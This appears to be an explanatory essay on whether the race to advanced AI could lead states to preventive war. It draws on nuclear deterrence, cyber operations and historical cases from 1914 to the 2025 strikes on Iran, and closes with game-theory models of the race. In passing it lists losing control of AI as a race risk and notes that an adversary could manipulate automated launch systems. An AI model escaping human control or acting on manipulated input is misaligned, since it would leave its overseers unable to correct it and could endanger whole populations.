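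If one nuclear power built an excellent missile shield, its rival would have other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. It could use hypersonic missiles or weapons in partial orbit, which can change course unpredictably. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences could not stop, apparently in part because it fears American missile defence. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, Russia could move its submarines into Lake Baikal, and China could use Lake Qinghai.

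Decoys also weaken the argument from falling costs. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. If each missile released nine convincing decoys at $10,000 each, the attacker would pay $1.09 million for the ten objects, and the defender would pay $1 million to shoot at each of them once. The decoys would almost cancel the defender's tenfold cost advantage. The defender's AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but the attacker would have a strong incentive to hide the data needed to do so.

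Fearon's hardest point to answer is that B could not test its plan. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that depend on sensors, missiles and the people who operate them, and every step must work on the first attempt. An AI might estimate the chance of success at 99.9 per cent, but B's president would have no past cases to show whether such estimates were reliable. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept a claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were, or risk the country on it.

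Fearon allows one exception, which is an AI that could control the minds of A's leaders or officers. He does not know what A could do in that case, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among A's five worst problems.

### Cyberattack as a military weapon

AI already has clear military uses in cyberspace. UK AISI and CAISI ran a simulated attack on a company network in July 2026, and the best American models completed most of the steps. Pimpale thinks AI's ability to find software flaws could help an attacker confuse or delay a rival's warning systems, though probably not take them over.

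Disabling a nuclear command system would be much harder. Lalwani says the American system consists of more than 150 smaller systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command centres. Some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy says that an attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and that A, if it discovered the intrusion, might treat it as the start of a nuclear attack. B also could not rehearse the attack on its target, as testers do when they run repeated simulated attacks on a company. It could practise only on a model of A's secret network, which would be no more accurate than B's knowledge of that network.

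Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. Fearon expects A to recover its communications unless B follows up with a physical attack or overthrows A's government. A's forces might also retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

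The war in Ukraine also suggests caution about how much cyberattacks can achieve. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that Russia has every incentive to use its full range of cyberweapons there, yet cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society. The AI models of 2026 may be more capable than the tools used in past attacks, but better hacking alone does not give an attacker access to air-gapped systems, which are physically disconnected from outside networks.

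### Limited wars and the first-mover advantage

Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state values. B might use AI to seize disputed territory or defeat A's non-nuclear allies, expecting A not to risk its own cities to stop it. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

Weisiger expects the first country to use AGI in war to gain less than many people think. Military opponents try to be unpredictable, and superior intelligence cannot fully overcome their unpredictability. For example, if one player in a coin-matching game chooses heads or tails at random, even a perfect opponent will win only half the time. Germany conquered France in 1940 by taking a great risk, and Allied generals could have cut off the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. AI might have identified that plan as the best gamble available,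 but the plan would still have been risky.

AI could also act faster than people, perhaps by directing swarms of drones. But in Ukraine both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Advanced armies have so much firepower that any successful system soon becomes a target, and the army using it must constantly replace its losses. B's rate of drone production would therefore limit what its AI could achieve. Weisiger expects AGI to give a large advantage over poorly equipped armies but a smaller one over a modern army without it.

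Fearon agrees that AI would probably favour the defender, since attacking troops must cross open ground under more accurate fire. But he worries that a state could briefly gain a large advantage in conventional war if it could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's communications. Such a shift could still encourage preventive war over a limited stake, because a state can have reason to fight long before its rival is strong enough to dominate the world.

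### Where deterrents are weaker

Fearon's confidence applies to states with well-prepared nuclear forces, but some arsenals are small or badly placed. If A had 30 warheads instead of 300, and B had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that none would get through would rise from 5 to 74 per cent. Lalwani says American defences could probably stop a single intercontinental missile, but that a large barrage would defeat them.

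Forces can also become vulnerable because their owner is slow to adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy became good at tracking them. It was never able to destroy them all at once, but the case shows that even a superpower can leave part of its deterrent exposed for years.

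Winter-Levy therefore thinks the main question is whether AI improves faster than states can protect their weapons. Satellites and interceptors take years to build, and A would see B deploying them. But if B used better software to analyse intelligence it already had, A might not notice that its launchers had become easier to find. Very fast improvement in AI could create a dangerous period before A responded, although B would still need time to test the software, change its plans and train its forces.

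B could also gain from an imperfect strike. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, though many academics hold that once a state can retaliate at all, the relative size of the surviving forces matters little. If AI reduced the number of A's warheads likely to reach B from 300 to five, five might still be enough to deter an attack in peacetime. But in a crisis, B could threaten escalation more credibly than before, and A might have to concede more even if B never fired.

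Superintelligence might also find a method that no human has thought of, and Fearon's countermeasures work only against threats that A can recognise in time. But B would still have to build whatever the method required and trust it without a full test. For now, the evidence favours Fearon on large and varied arsenals such as Russia's. It is less reassuring for states with few warheads or only one way to deliver them.

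### When belief is enough

A state may react dangerously if it believes a rival can disarm it, even if the rival cannot. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that states are more likely to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed if they lack confidence in their second strike. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode that confidence.

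A frightened state could make its forces harder to destroy by letting junior commanders launch weapons, or by communicating less with its submarines. Winter-Levy notes that such measures also make accidents more likely. The state might also adopt a policy of launching as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. Pimpale expects states to start taking such steps before a rival finishes building the systems they fear. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

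AI could also make warnings harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) explains that officials may mistake a failure in an AI system for an enemy attack because they cannot see how the system reached its result. They may also have less time to check the warning. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed his country's satellite warning of an American missile attack.

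Suppose A receives a similar warning during a crisis and puts the chance that it is real at 2 per cent. If A expects 30 of its warheads to survive an attack, it can wait for proof and still retaliate. If A thinks none would survive, waiting carries a 2 per cent risk of leaving it unable to retaliate, while launching carries a 98 per cent risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A cannot confirm that its deterrent is safe by testing it against a real attack, even if B has no system that can find A's weapons.

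## What did states do when they feared a rival's rise in the past?

Germany went to war in 1914 partly because its generals thought Russia would be too strong to fight by 1917. Between 1945 and 1949, by contrast, the United States let the Soviet Union work on an atomic bomb, although the Soviets could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons if attacked. Both governments had to decide whether to act while they were still ahead, and neither knew how strong its rival would become.

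### Germany in 1914

Russia lost a war to Japan in 1905, but its economy then grew quickly, and it planned to finish a large expansion of its army by 1917. French loans helped pay for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border sooner. Germany's war plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready. Levy notes that German military leaders were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia on its own, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together.

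Although German officers could count Russia's regiments and railway lines, they couldn't know how well the larger army would fight. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war while Germany could still win it.

In July 1914 Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, which Russia was likely to defend. A state that wants a preventive war may prefer to provoke its rival into acting first, so that the rival takes the blame. Levy says this is why German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

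Historians still disagree about how much Germany's fear of Russia mattered. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted to make their country a world power, in which case Russia's rearmament affected the timing of the war more than its purpose. Copeland treats Russia's expected rise as the main cause. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility among several governments that misread one another.

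Nobody can say whether the forecast for 1917 was right. By then the Russian army was falling apart and a revolution had overthrown the tsar, but three years of war had done much to cause both. A state that attacks a rival's AI programme might also never learn whether its forecast was right, because the attack would destroy the evidence of what the programme would have achieved. The state would also have much less information to base its forecast on than Moltke did, since no AI programme has a known completion date.

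### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders feared running out of oil and falling far behind the US Navy. About four-fifths of Japan's oil came from the United States, which froze Japanese assets in July 1941 and in effect stopped selling Japan oil. A year earlier, Congress had approved a huge warship-building programme.

Japanese planners had fairly good figures for how fast their oil reserves and relative naval strength would decline. The oil would last about two years at most, so Japan used up at least 4 per cent of it in each month of negotiation. The planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944.

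In December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Its leaders hoped the United States would accept a settlement rather than fight a long war. According to a History News Network essay, the attack instead made Americans determined to fight on.

Japan's leaders therefore judged their country's decline correctly but misjudged their enemy. Better measurements of AI would not prevent that kind of mistake. American officials also misjudged the effect of their oil embargo, which they meant to restrain Japan but which gave its leaders a deadline for acting.

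### Israel's attack on Osirak

In 1981 Israel feared that Iraq would use Osirak, a French-built research reactor, to make plutonium for a bomb. The reactor was a single building in a known place, and international inspectors visited it. Israeli leaders expected it to start operating within months, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June.

Later research suggests that the attack encouraged the programme it was meant to stop. Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. Afterwards Saddam Hussein secretly started one, using enriched uranium instead of plutonium. Inspectors uncovered most of it only after the Gulf War of 1991.

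Defenders of the attack can reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Israel also destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not retaliate or, as far as anyone knows, rebuild it. Levy considers three factors important in such cases: how the victim will respond, how much damage a limited strike will do, and how long the victim needs to rebuild.

A large data centre is as easy to find as Osirak was. If Iraq's response is a guide, a government that lost one to an attack might move its AI work to smaller or better hidden sites and give it a more military purpose. The attacker would then know less about the programme than before.

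### The invasion of Iraq

In 2003 the American government said it feared that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had kept chemical and biological weapons. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. In March 2003 international inspectors reported that they had found no sign that Iraq had revived the programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month.

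The estimate was wrong. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq's earlier deception had made its denials hard to believe, and Saddam had left some doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran. It is less clear how far the false estimate caused the war. Levy writes that American leaders justified the war mainly by appealing to popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear capability. They may have had other reasons too.

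An AI developer may also have reasons to seem stronger than it is. A company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could frighten a foreign government that cannot check the claim.

### The attacks on Iran

Iran's nuclear programme worried Israel and the United States for more than two decades. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the two countries, damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and expanded the programme.

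By June 2025, inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb, but Israel claimed to have evidence of work on one. Outsiders therefore knew much more about Iran's material than about its intentions.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. An early American assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay could be up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. By March 2026, Iran and the United States were fighting again.

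Nobody knows whether Iran would have built a bomb in 2025 had it not been attacked. For AI, the most relevant result of the attack may be that inspectors lost access to Iran's programme. A strike that delays a rival's programme by a year but ends all outside access to it could leave the attacker more afraid at the end of that year than at the start.

### Britain and France in 1936

Restraint can also be a mistake. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany where treaties barred it from keeping soldiers. Both France and Britain could see that Germany was rearming. France most feared its growing army, and Britain feared its bombers, but neither used force.

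Levy cites Scott Silverstone's finding that British leaders doubted a preventive war would solve their security problem. They also feared it would divide the public and leave an unstable peace that few people accepted as legitimate. Levy and Norrin Ripsman argue that the critical factor was that Britain expected Germany's advantage to be temporary and wanted time to rearm.

Britain and France chose not to fight Germany in 1936 but had to in 1939, when it was much stronger, and many people have since argued that they should have fought earlier. A state that refuses to attack a rival's AI programme because it expects to catch up would also be betting that waiting won't leave it in a weaker position. That bet would be riskier if AI began to speed up its own development.

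### The American nuclear monopoly

After 1945, American officials feared the day the Soviet Union could bomb American cities. Soviet ground forces could already overrun much of Western Europe, and the United States relied on its atomic bombs to offset this advantage.

American intelligence badly misjudged how long the country's nuclear monopoly would last. In October 1946, the CIA's analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 (Steury, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, 2005). Further work made the forecast more precise but less accurate. By the summer of 1948, the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even remotely possible and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts circulated the same dates again on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. According to the National Security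 Archive, which publishes declassified documents, they repeated the 1953 date in September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

The analysts had based their forecast largely on uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that could help process it. Steury explains that these two facts convinced the analysts that the Soviet programme was contained. They then used the history of the American project as a timetable for the Soviet one. This left out what the Soviets had gained from spies, published information and German scientists, and from knowing that a bomb would work.

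Evidence from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, should have made the analysts doubt the forecast. In January 1947 a source there reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The Soviets could use the calcium to extract uranium metal, and the quantity implied that they might be making as much as 60 tons of it a month. The analysts noticed the discrepancy but trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore. In fact it was mining usable deposits in the Urals.

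The Soviet case closely resembles AI today, with chips as the scarce material. A follower in AI also knows from the leader's success that the goal is possible. The Soviet case shows that a government can carefully count a rival's supply of the scarce material and still misjudge the rival's progress by years.

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the US monopoly on atomic weapons ended. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how widespread the idea was among senior officers. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that destroying an enemy's bombers before it could use them was defence, not aggression. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States prepare to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked those paragraphs for the president's attention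 and did not argue against them.

Preventive war never became official policy. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against assuming that the later policy of deterrence already guided planning in these years, when most planners were thinking about how to win a war.

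Their own studies suggested that winning would be difficult. A report to the Joint Chiefs in 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the public's will to fight, and might even strengthen it.

NSC-68, a policy paper that American officials wrote for Truman in 1950, rejected preventive war on similar grounds. It argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still occupy most of Europe and Asia. NSC-68 also argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that it would be hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. It made an exception for striking preemptively when an enemy attack was already on its way.

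Their alternative was to build up the United States' other forces while its atomic superiority still discouraged a Soviet attack. NSC-68 warned that Soviet nuclear strength might create a disastrous situation in 1954 if American programmes did not change. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown from declassified papers that anxiety about this shift, and interest in preventive war, lasted well into the early 1950s.

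The officials correctly expected the Soviet Union to catch up but misjudged when it would. The disaster they feared did not happen in 1954 or later. Burdette and Demelash judge that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. The American nuclear monopoly is the nearest historical test of that idea, and the United States did not attack. But it had few bombs at first and was not confident of a quick victory. A state that believed its AI could disarm a rival with little harm to itself would lack one of the strongest reasons the United States had for restraint.

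### China's bomb

In the early 1960s American leaders feared that nuclear weapons would make China more aggressive and encourage other countries to build their own. Although satellites and spy planes had photographed the main Chinese nuclear sites, American analysts still doubted in August 1964 that China would test a bomb before the end of the year. They thought China had too little plutonium, and did not realise that its first bomb would use enriched uranium.

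The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified files to reconstruct the American debate over whether to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or let the United States do so. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials also examined air strikes and sabotage, but a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance too little to justify the risks. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the next month.

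Five years later, after fighting on the Chinese border, the Soviet Union appeared to consider a strike of its own. In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Americans did not encourage it. Historians can't be sure whether Moscow was planning an attack or trying to frighten Beijing into negotiations, which began that autumn.

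China did become a nuclear power, as feared, but the worst political fears proved wrong. By 1972, eight years after China's first nuclear test, an American president was visiting Beijing and China was helping to balance the Soviet Union. Any government that attacks a rival's AI programme has to assume that the rival would still be hostile by the time the programme succeeded, an assumption that proved wrong about China.

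### The Soviet computer model

In the early 1980s the Soviet leadership feared that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began an intelligence operation called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB told officers abroad to look for signs such as unusual activity at defence ministries and blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, later said that Moscow had asked for alarming reports, so some officers sent them without believing them.

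The KGB also used a computer model to score Soviet power against American power, which was fixed at 100. According to a 1990 review for the US president, declassified in 2015, the model combined tens of thousands of pieces of military, economic and political data. Soviet experts thought a score of 60 to 70 was safe and 40 would be dangerously low. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

In November 1983, Soviet forces put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Historians dispute how close this came to war. The Soviet Union did not attack, and from 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reduce the burden of the arms race through negotiation.

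Soviet leaders correctly believed that their country was falling behind, but the United States was not planning to attack, as they feared. The model's score measured decline, which could suggest a preventive motive, while officers abroad looked for signs of an imminent attack, which could suggest a preemptive one. Someone who received both kinds of report could easily treat each as confirmation of the other. A modern government might ask an AI system to produce such a score from far more data, but the result would still depend on which data its officials chose to collect.

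### What separated action from restraint

A history that includes only wars makes feared power shifts look more dangerous than they are, because it leaves out the shifts that did not end in war. Suppose a researcher finds a feared shift behind each of 20 wars. If there were 200 feared shifts in all, 10 per cent led to war.

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow concluded in *Windows of opportunity* (1984) that states rarely go to war to exploit a temporary military advantage over a rival. Germany, for example, did not attack Russia in 1905, when Russia was losing to Japan and facing a revolution at home, even though it had a better opportunity then than in 1914.

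The cases of restraint have a selection problem too. Historians know about the American debate over China because officials wrote down their plans and the government later released them. Some leaders may have considered an attack and left no record, and others may never have noticed that they had an opportunity to attack. Without a complete list of cases, nobody can calculate how often fear leads to attack.

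One condition that made an attack more attractive in these cases was the expectation of small losses. Israel expected to destroy Osirak without a major war, while American planners in 1950 expected to lose much of Europe if they attacked. Japan was an exception, attacking a much stronger country because its leaders thought that waiting would be worse. None of the attacks described here was against a state with nuclear weapons, and even China's small arsenal may have helped to restrain the Soviet Union in 1969.

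To attack, a state also had to be able to find and reach its targets. Israel could reach the one building it feared most, but in the late 1940s the United States could not have been sure of finding every important Soviet nuclear site. Having targets within reach was not always enough to prompt an attack. American officials had photographs of China's nuclear sites and still held back.

Confidence in intelligence made states more likely to attack when a threat appeared close and to wait when it appeared distant. The United States invaded Iraq on a confident estimate that was wrong, but an equally confident and mistaken estimate of Soviet progress made it easier to put off a decision in the 1940s.

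The great powers' decisions may have depended most on whether they hoped to catch up. In 1950 the United States thought it could restore its position by rearming, as Britain had thought in 1936. German generals in 1914 and Japanese leaders in 1941 saw little chance of doing so. Levy gives a smaller example from the Middle East, where Egypt bought a large supply of Czech weapons in 1955. Israel then had a stronger reason to fight because it had failed to get matching arms from France or the United States.

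By these standards, the United States and China have good reasons for restraint today. Both have nuclear weapons, neither could be sure of destroying the other's AI industry, and China has some hope of catching up. They have less reason to refrain from sabotage, because they could expect less severe consequences. Stuxnet is the closest precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

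### Limits of the nuclear analogy

Most of these cases concern nuclear weapons, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect how tempted states are to attack and how likely an attack is to succeed.

AI is mainly a civilian technology. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did when it confronted the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

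States have sometimes feared a rival's technology even when it had civilian uses. The Trans-Siberian Railway carried settlers and goods, but Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because the railway, then nearly complete, would also let Russia move troops to East Asia much more easily. A data centre used both to run an online shop and to design weapons would present a similar problem.

Levy points out that common statistical measures of national power would have missed the railway, the Czech arms sale and Iraq's nuclear programme. Each was a sudden gain in a particular kind of strength that barely changed the usual totals of soldiers, steel and population. An AI breakthrough could be just as hard to see in such figures.

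Trained AI models are also easy to copy, so their owner can keep copies in many places. A state that loses its enriched uranium, by contrast, needs months or years to make more. An attacker could destroy the chips that run a model, which are expensive and slow to replace, but it could not destroy the model itself the way Israel destroyed a reactor.

The last difference is that AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test. Within days of the first Soviet test in 1949, an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from it, and three weeks later Truman could tell the public that the American monopoly on the bomb was over. After that, advocates of preventive war had to argue for attacking a country that had the bomb. AI may improve by many small steps, none of which proves that a rival has become too strong to attack. A government could therefore go on believing it still had time to act when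 the rival was already too strong.

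## How likely is an attack over the race to advanced AI?

History does not show how often fear of a rival's rise leads to an attack, so researchers estimate the risk for AI by reasoning about incentives, building simple models and asking people to act out crises. Burdette and Demelash judge that a war over AGI is unlikely. Katzke and Futerman are more worried. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), they list great-power conflict as one of three critical risks of a race to superintelligence, along with losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how powerful AI will be.

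### What a potential attacker would weigh

Burdette and Demelash later revised their paper for RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the revised paper's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well the available ways of preventing it would work, what the state would lose by using them, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable.

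Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, the state that is behind can hope to catch up.

A leader who expects AI to improve itself rapidly will probably believe that the shift in power will be large, fast and lasting, so these three beliefs tend to occur together. If a leader had a 20 per cent chance of holding each belief, the chance of holding all three could be close to 20 per cent. It would be under 1 per cent if the beliefs were independent.

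A state that fears such a shift must also believe that force would prevent it before it would attack. Stopping AI development by force is harder than destroying a single reactor, because the developer can spread its computers over many sites and copy its models.

The third variable, cost, includes the risk that a limited attack grows into a general war. In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought they could use force to escape domination without starting a war that would lead to it anyway. State A would have to believe that B was hostile enough to destroy its independence later, yet restrained enough not to escalate if attacked now. It is hard to believe both about a nuclear power, but easier about a rival that could not hit back effectively, so a weaker country with a promising AI programme might be in more danger than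 the United States or China.

Even a large shift in power towards state B gives state A little reason to attack if A expects to live peacefully with a stronger B. Burdette and Demelash's fourth variable covers A's fear of extreme demands from B as well as its fear of war.

Burdette and Demelash base their low estimate on three scenarios. There are good reasons for their view that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that had AGI would know that the technology worked and how much it was worth, while a state trying to stop the first AGI would be acting on a forecast. A state with AGI might also have better weapons. But it would have less to fear while it was ahead, and the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without a war.

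Clark concludes that the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will be immensely powerful. This creates a dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely. But belief in AGI mainly affects the first of the four variables. A leader who was convinced of AGI's importance but doubted that bombing would work might instead spend more on research or steal the rival's models.

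### The case for a higher estimate

Katzke and Futerman start from the case people make for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. On these assumptions, the United States seems to have a strong reason to build superintelligence before anyone else, but China also has a strong reason to stop the United States. An American official who expects the technology to be decisive therefore cannot consistently expect rivals to let the United States build it unopposed.

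Delaney reaches a similar conclusion from bargaining theory, and says his analysis made him think war caused by AI was more likely than he had believed. In his view, accepting a rival's lead in superintelligence would be far better than risking nuclear war if the rival could guarantee that it would share the economic benefits and leave other countries alone, but the commitment problem prevents it from giving that guarantee. Delaney notes that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, make essentially the same case that a state could rationally attack first.

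It is uncertain whether China would feel threatened enough to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that China will watch American AI closely and that American security is probably too weak to hide technical progress. If so, Chinese leaders' fears should at least partly reflect what American AI can do. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, Beijing might ignore the danger for years and then recognise it suddenly, with little time to consider anything except force.

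Rendall and colleagues describe other ways a race could lead to war, even if no government decided to attack an AI programme. Weaker states that were losing ground might automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons. An adversary could manipulate those AI systems, and officials might trust them too much in a crisis. Third parties could also use AI to spread false information while leaders were struggling with too much data. Burdette and Demelash's study of preventive attacks doesn't cover these dangers, so the total risk of war from AI is higher than the risk they assess. Rendall and colleagues also mention effects that could reduce the total risk, such as AI that helps states monitor arms control agreements or make binding commitments.

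The low and high estimates conflict less than they appear to, because Katzke and Futerman begin by assuming a decisive advantage, whereas Burdette and Demelash also consider how likely leaders are to expect one. If there were a 10 per cent chance that leaders would come to expect a decisive advantage in time to act, and a 30 per cent chance that they would then attack, the overall risk would be 3 per cent. One researcher could reasonably call an attack unlikely at that level of risk, while another could reasonably call the risk alarming.

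### Would an attack stop a programme or only delay it?

An AI programme has many more parts than the single reactor building that Israel bombed in Iraq. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

An attacker might not have to hit every data centre. Training the largest models requires many chips with fast connections between them, so the few sites that can do this matter more than the rest. But destroying even half of B's chips might not delay its training much. If B normally used a third of its chips for training and the rest to serve customers, it could still train at full speed after the attack by cutting its service to customers by three-quarters. It would lose revenue, and the surviving chips would have to be close enough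 together or well enough connected for training.

Copies of B's trained models would probably survive too. Even a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. B could run its models again as soon as it found more chips. B's surviving engineers would also remember which methods had worked and which had failed, so they could probably do the work faster the second time.

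If the attacking state is behind, the attack also has to delay its rival by more than the rival's lead. Suppose B is seven months ahead of A. If A's attack delays B by four months, B is still three months ahead and now has a reason to retaliate. If the attack delays B by twelve months, A takes a five-month lead, as long as B does not damage A's programme in return.

A five-month delay could be valuable to A if AI was by then speeding up its own development. But B would then fear permanent inferiority, which had been A's motive for war, and would have five months in which to attack A. A temporary delay would therefore leave the commitment problem unsolved.

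A leading state gains more than a trailing one from delaying its rival by the same amount. If B set A back by twelve months, B's lead would grow from seven months to nineteen, and even a short delay would help. This is another reason an attack to preserve a monopoly might look more attractive than an attack to prevent one. However, B would probably have to attack again whenever A rebuilt.

A state would also find it hard to time an attack. RAND doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. If the state attacked years before its rival's breakthrough, the rival could replace its chips in time, but if it waited for clear proof, the rival might already have copied the finished model.

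Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 shows that a state may target them in wartime, but it is weak evidence that a state would start a war to slow a rival's AI. Those data centres were in two smaller countries without nuclear weapons, whereas bombing one in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the home territory of the United States or China, both of which have nuclear weapons.

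### What models of the race show

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of AGI development without knowing the other's choice. A country that accelerates takes fewer precautions, so any AGI it develops carries greater risks. Exactly one of the two develops AGI. That country receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B from adopting the technology later.

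In an illustrative version of this game, the first country gains 10 and the second gains 4. Each has an even chance of coming first if they choose the same pace, so two countries that keep to the normal pace can each expect 7. If only one accelerates, it always wins. An accelerated programme also does some harm to both countries:

| Harm to each country from accelerated AGI | Both keep to the normal pace | Both accelerate | Only one accelerates |
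|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 each | 5 each | 8 for the country that accelerates, 2 for the other |
| 4 | 7 each | 3 each | 6 for the country that accelerates, 0 for the other |

When the harm is 2, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so they end up with 5 each, although both would have preferred the 7 they would get by keeping to the normal pace. When the harm is 4, a country that expects its rival to keep to the normal pace should do the same, because it would get 7 instead of 6. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too and get 3 instead of nothing. The countries then have a problem of trust, which they could solve by convincing each other that neither would accelerate. In this version, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a problem of trust when the harm exceeds 3, which is half the difference between the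 two prizes.

This agrees with the main result of Abraham and colleagues. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, countries are more likely to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Countries in the model cannot attack each other, so it does not give the probability of a war. It also assumes that both countries have the same information and beliefs about the benefits and dangers of AGI, whereas real governments may race or fight because their beliefs differ.

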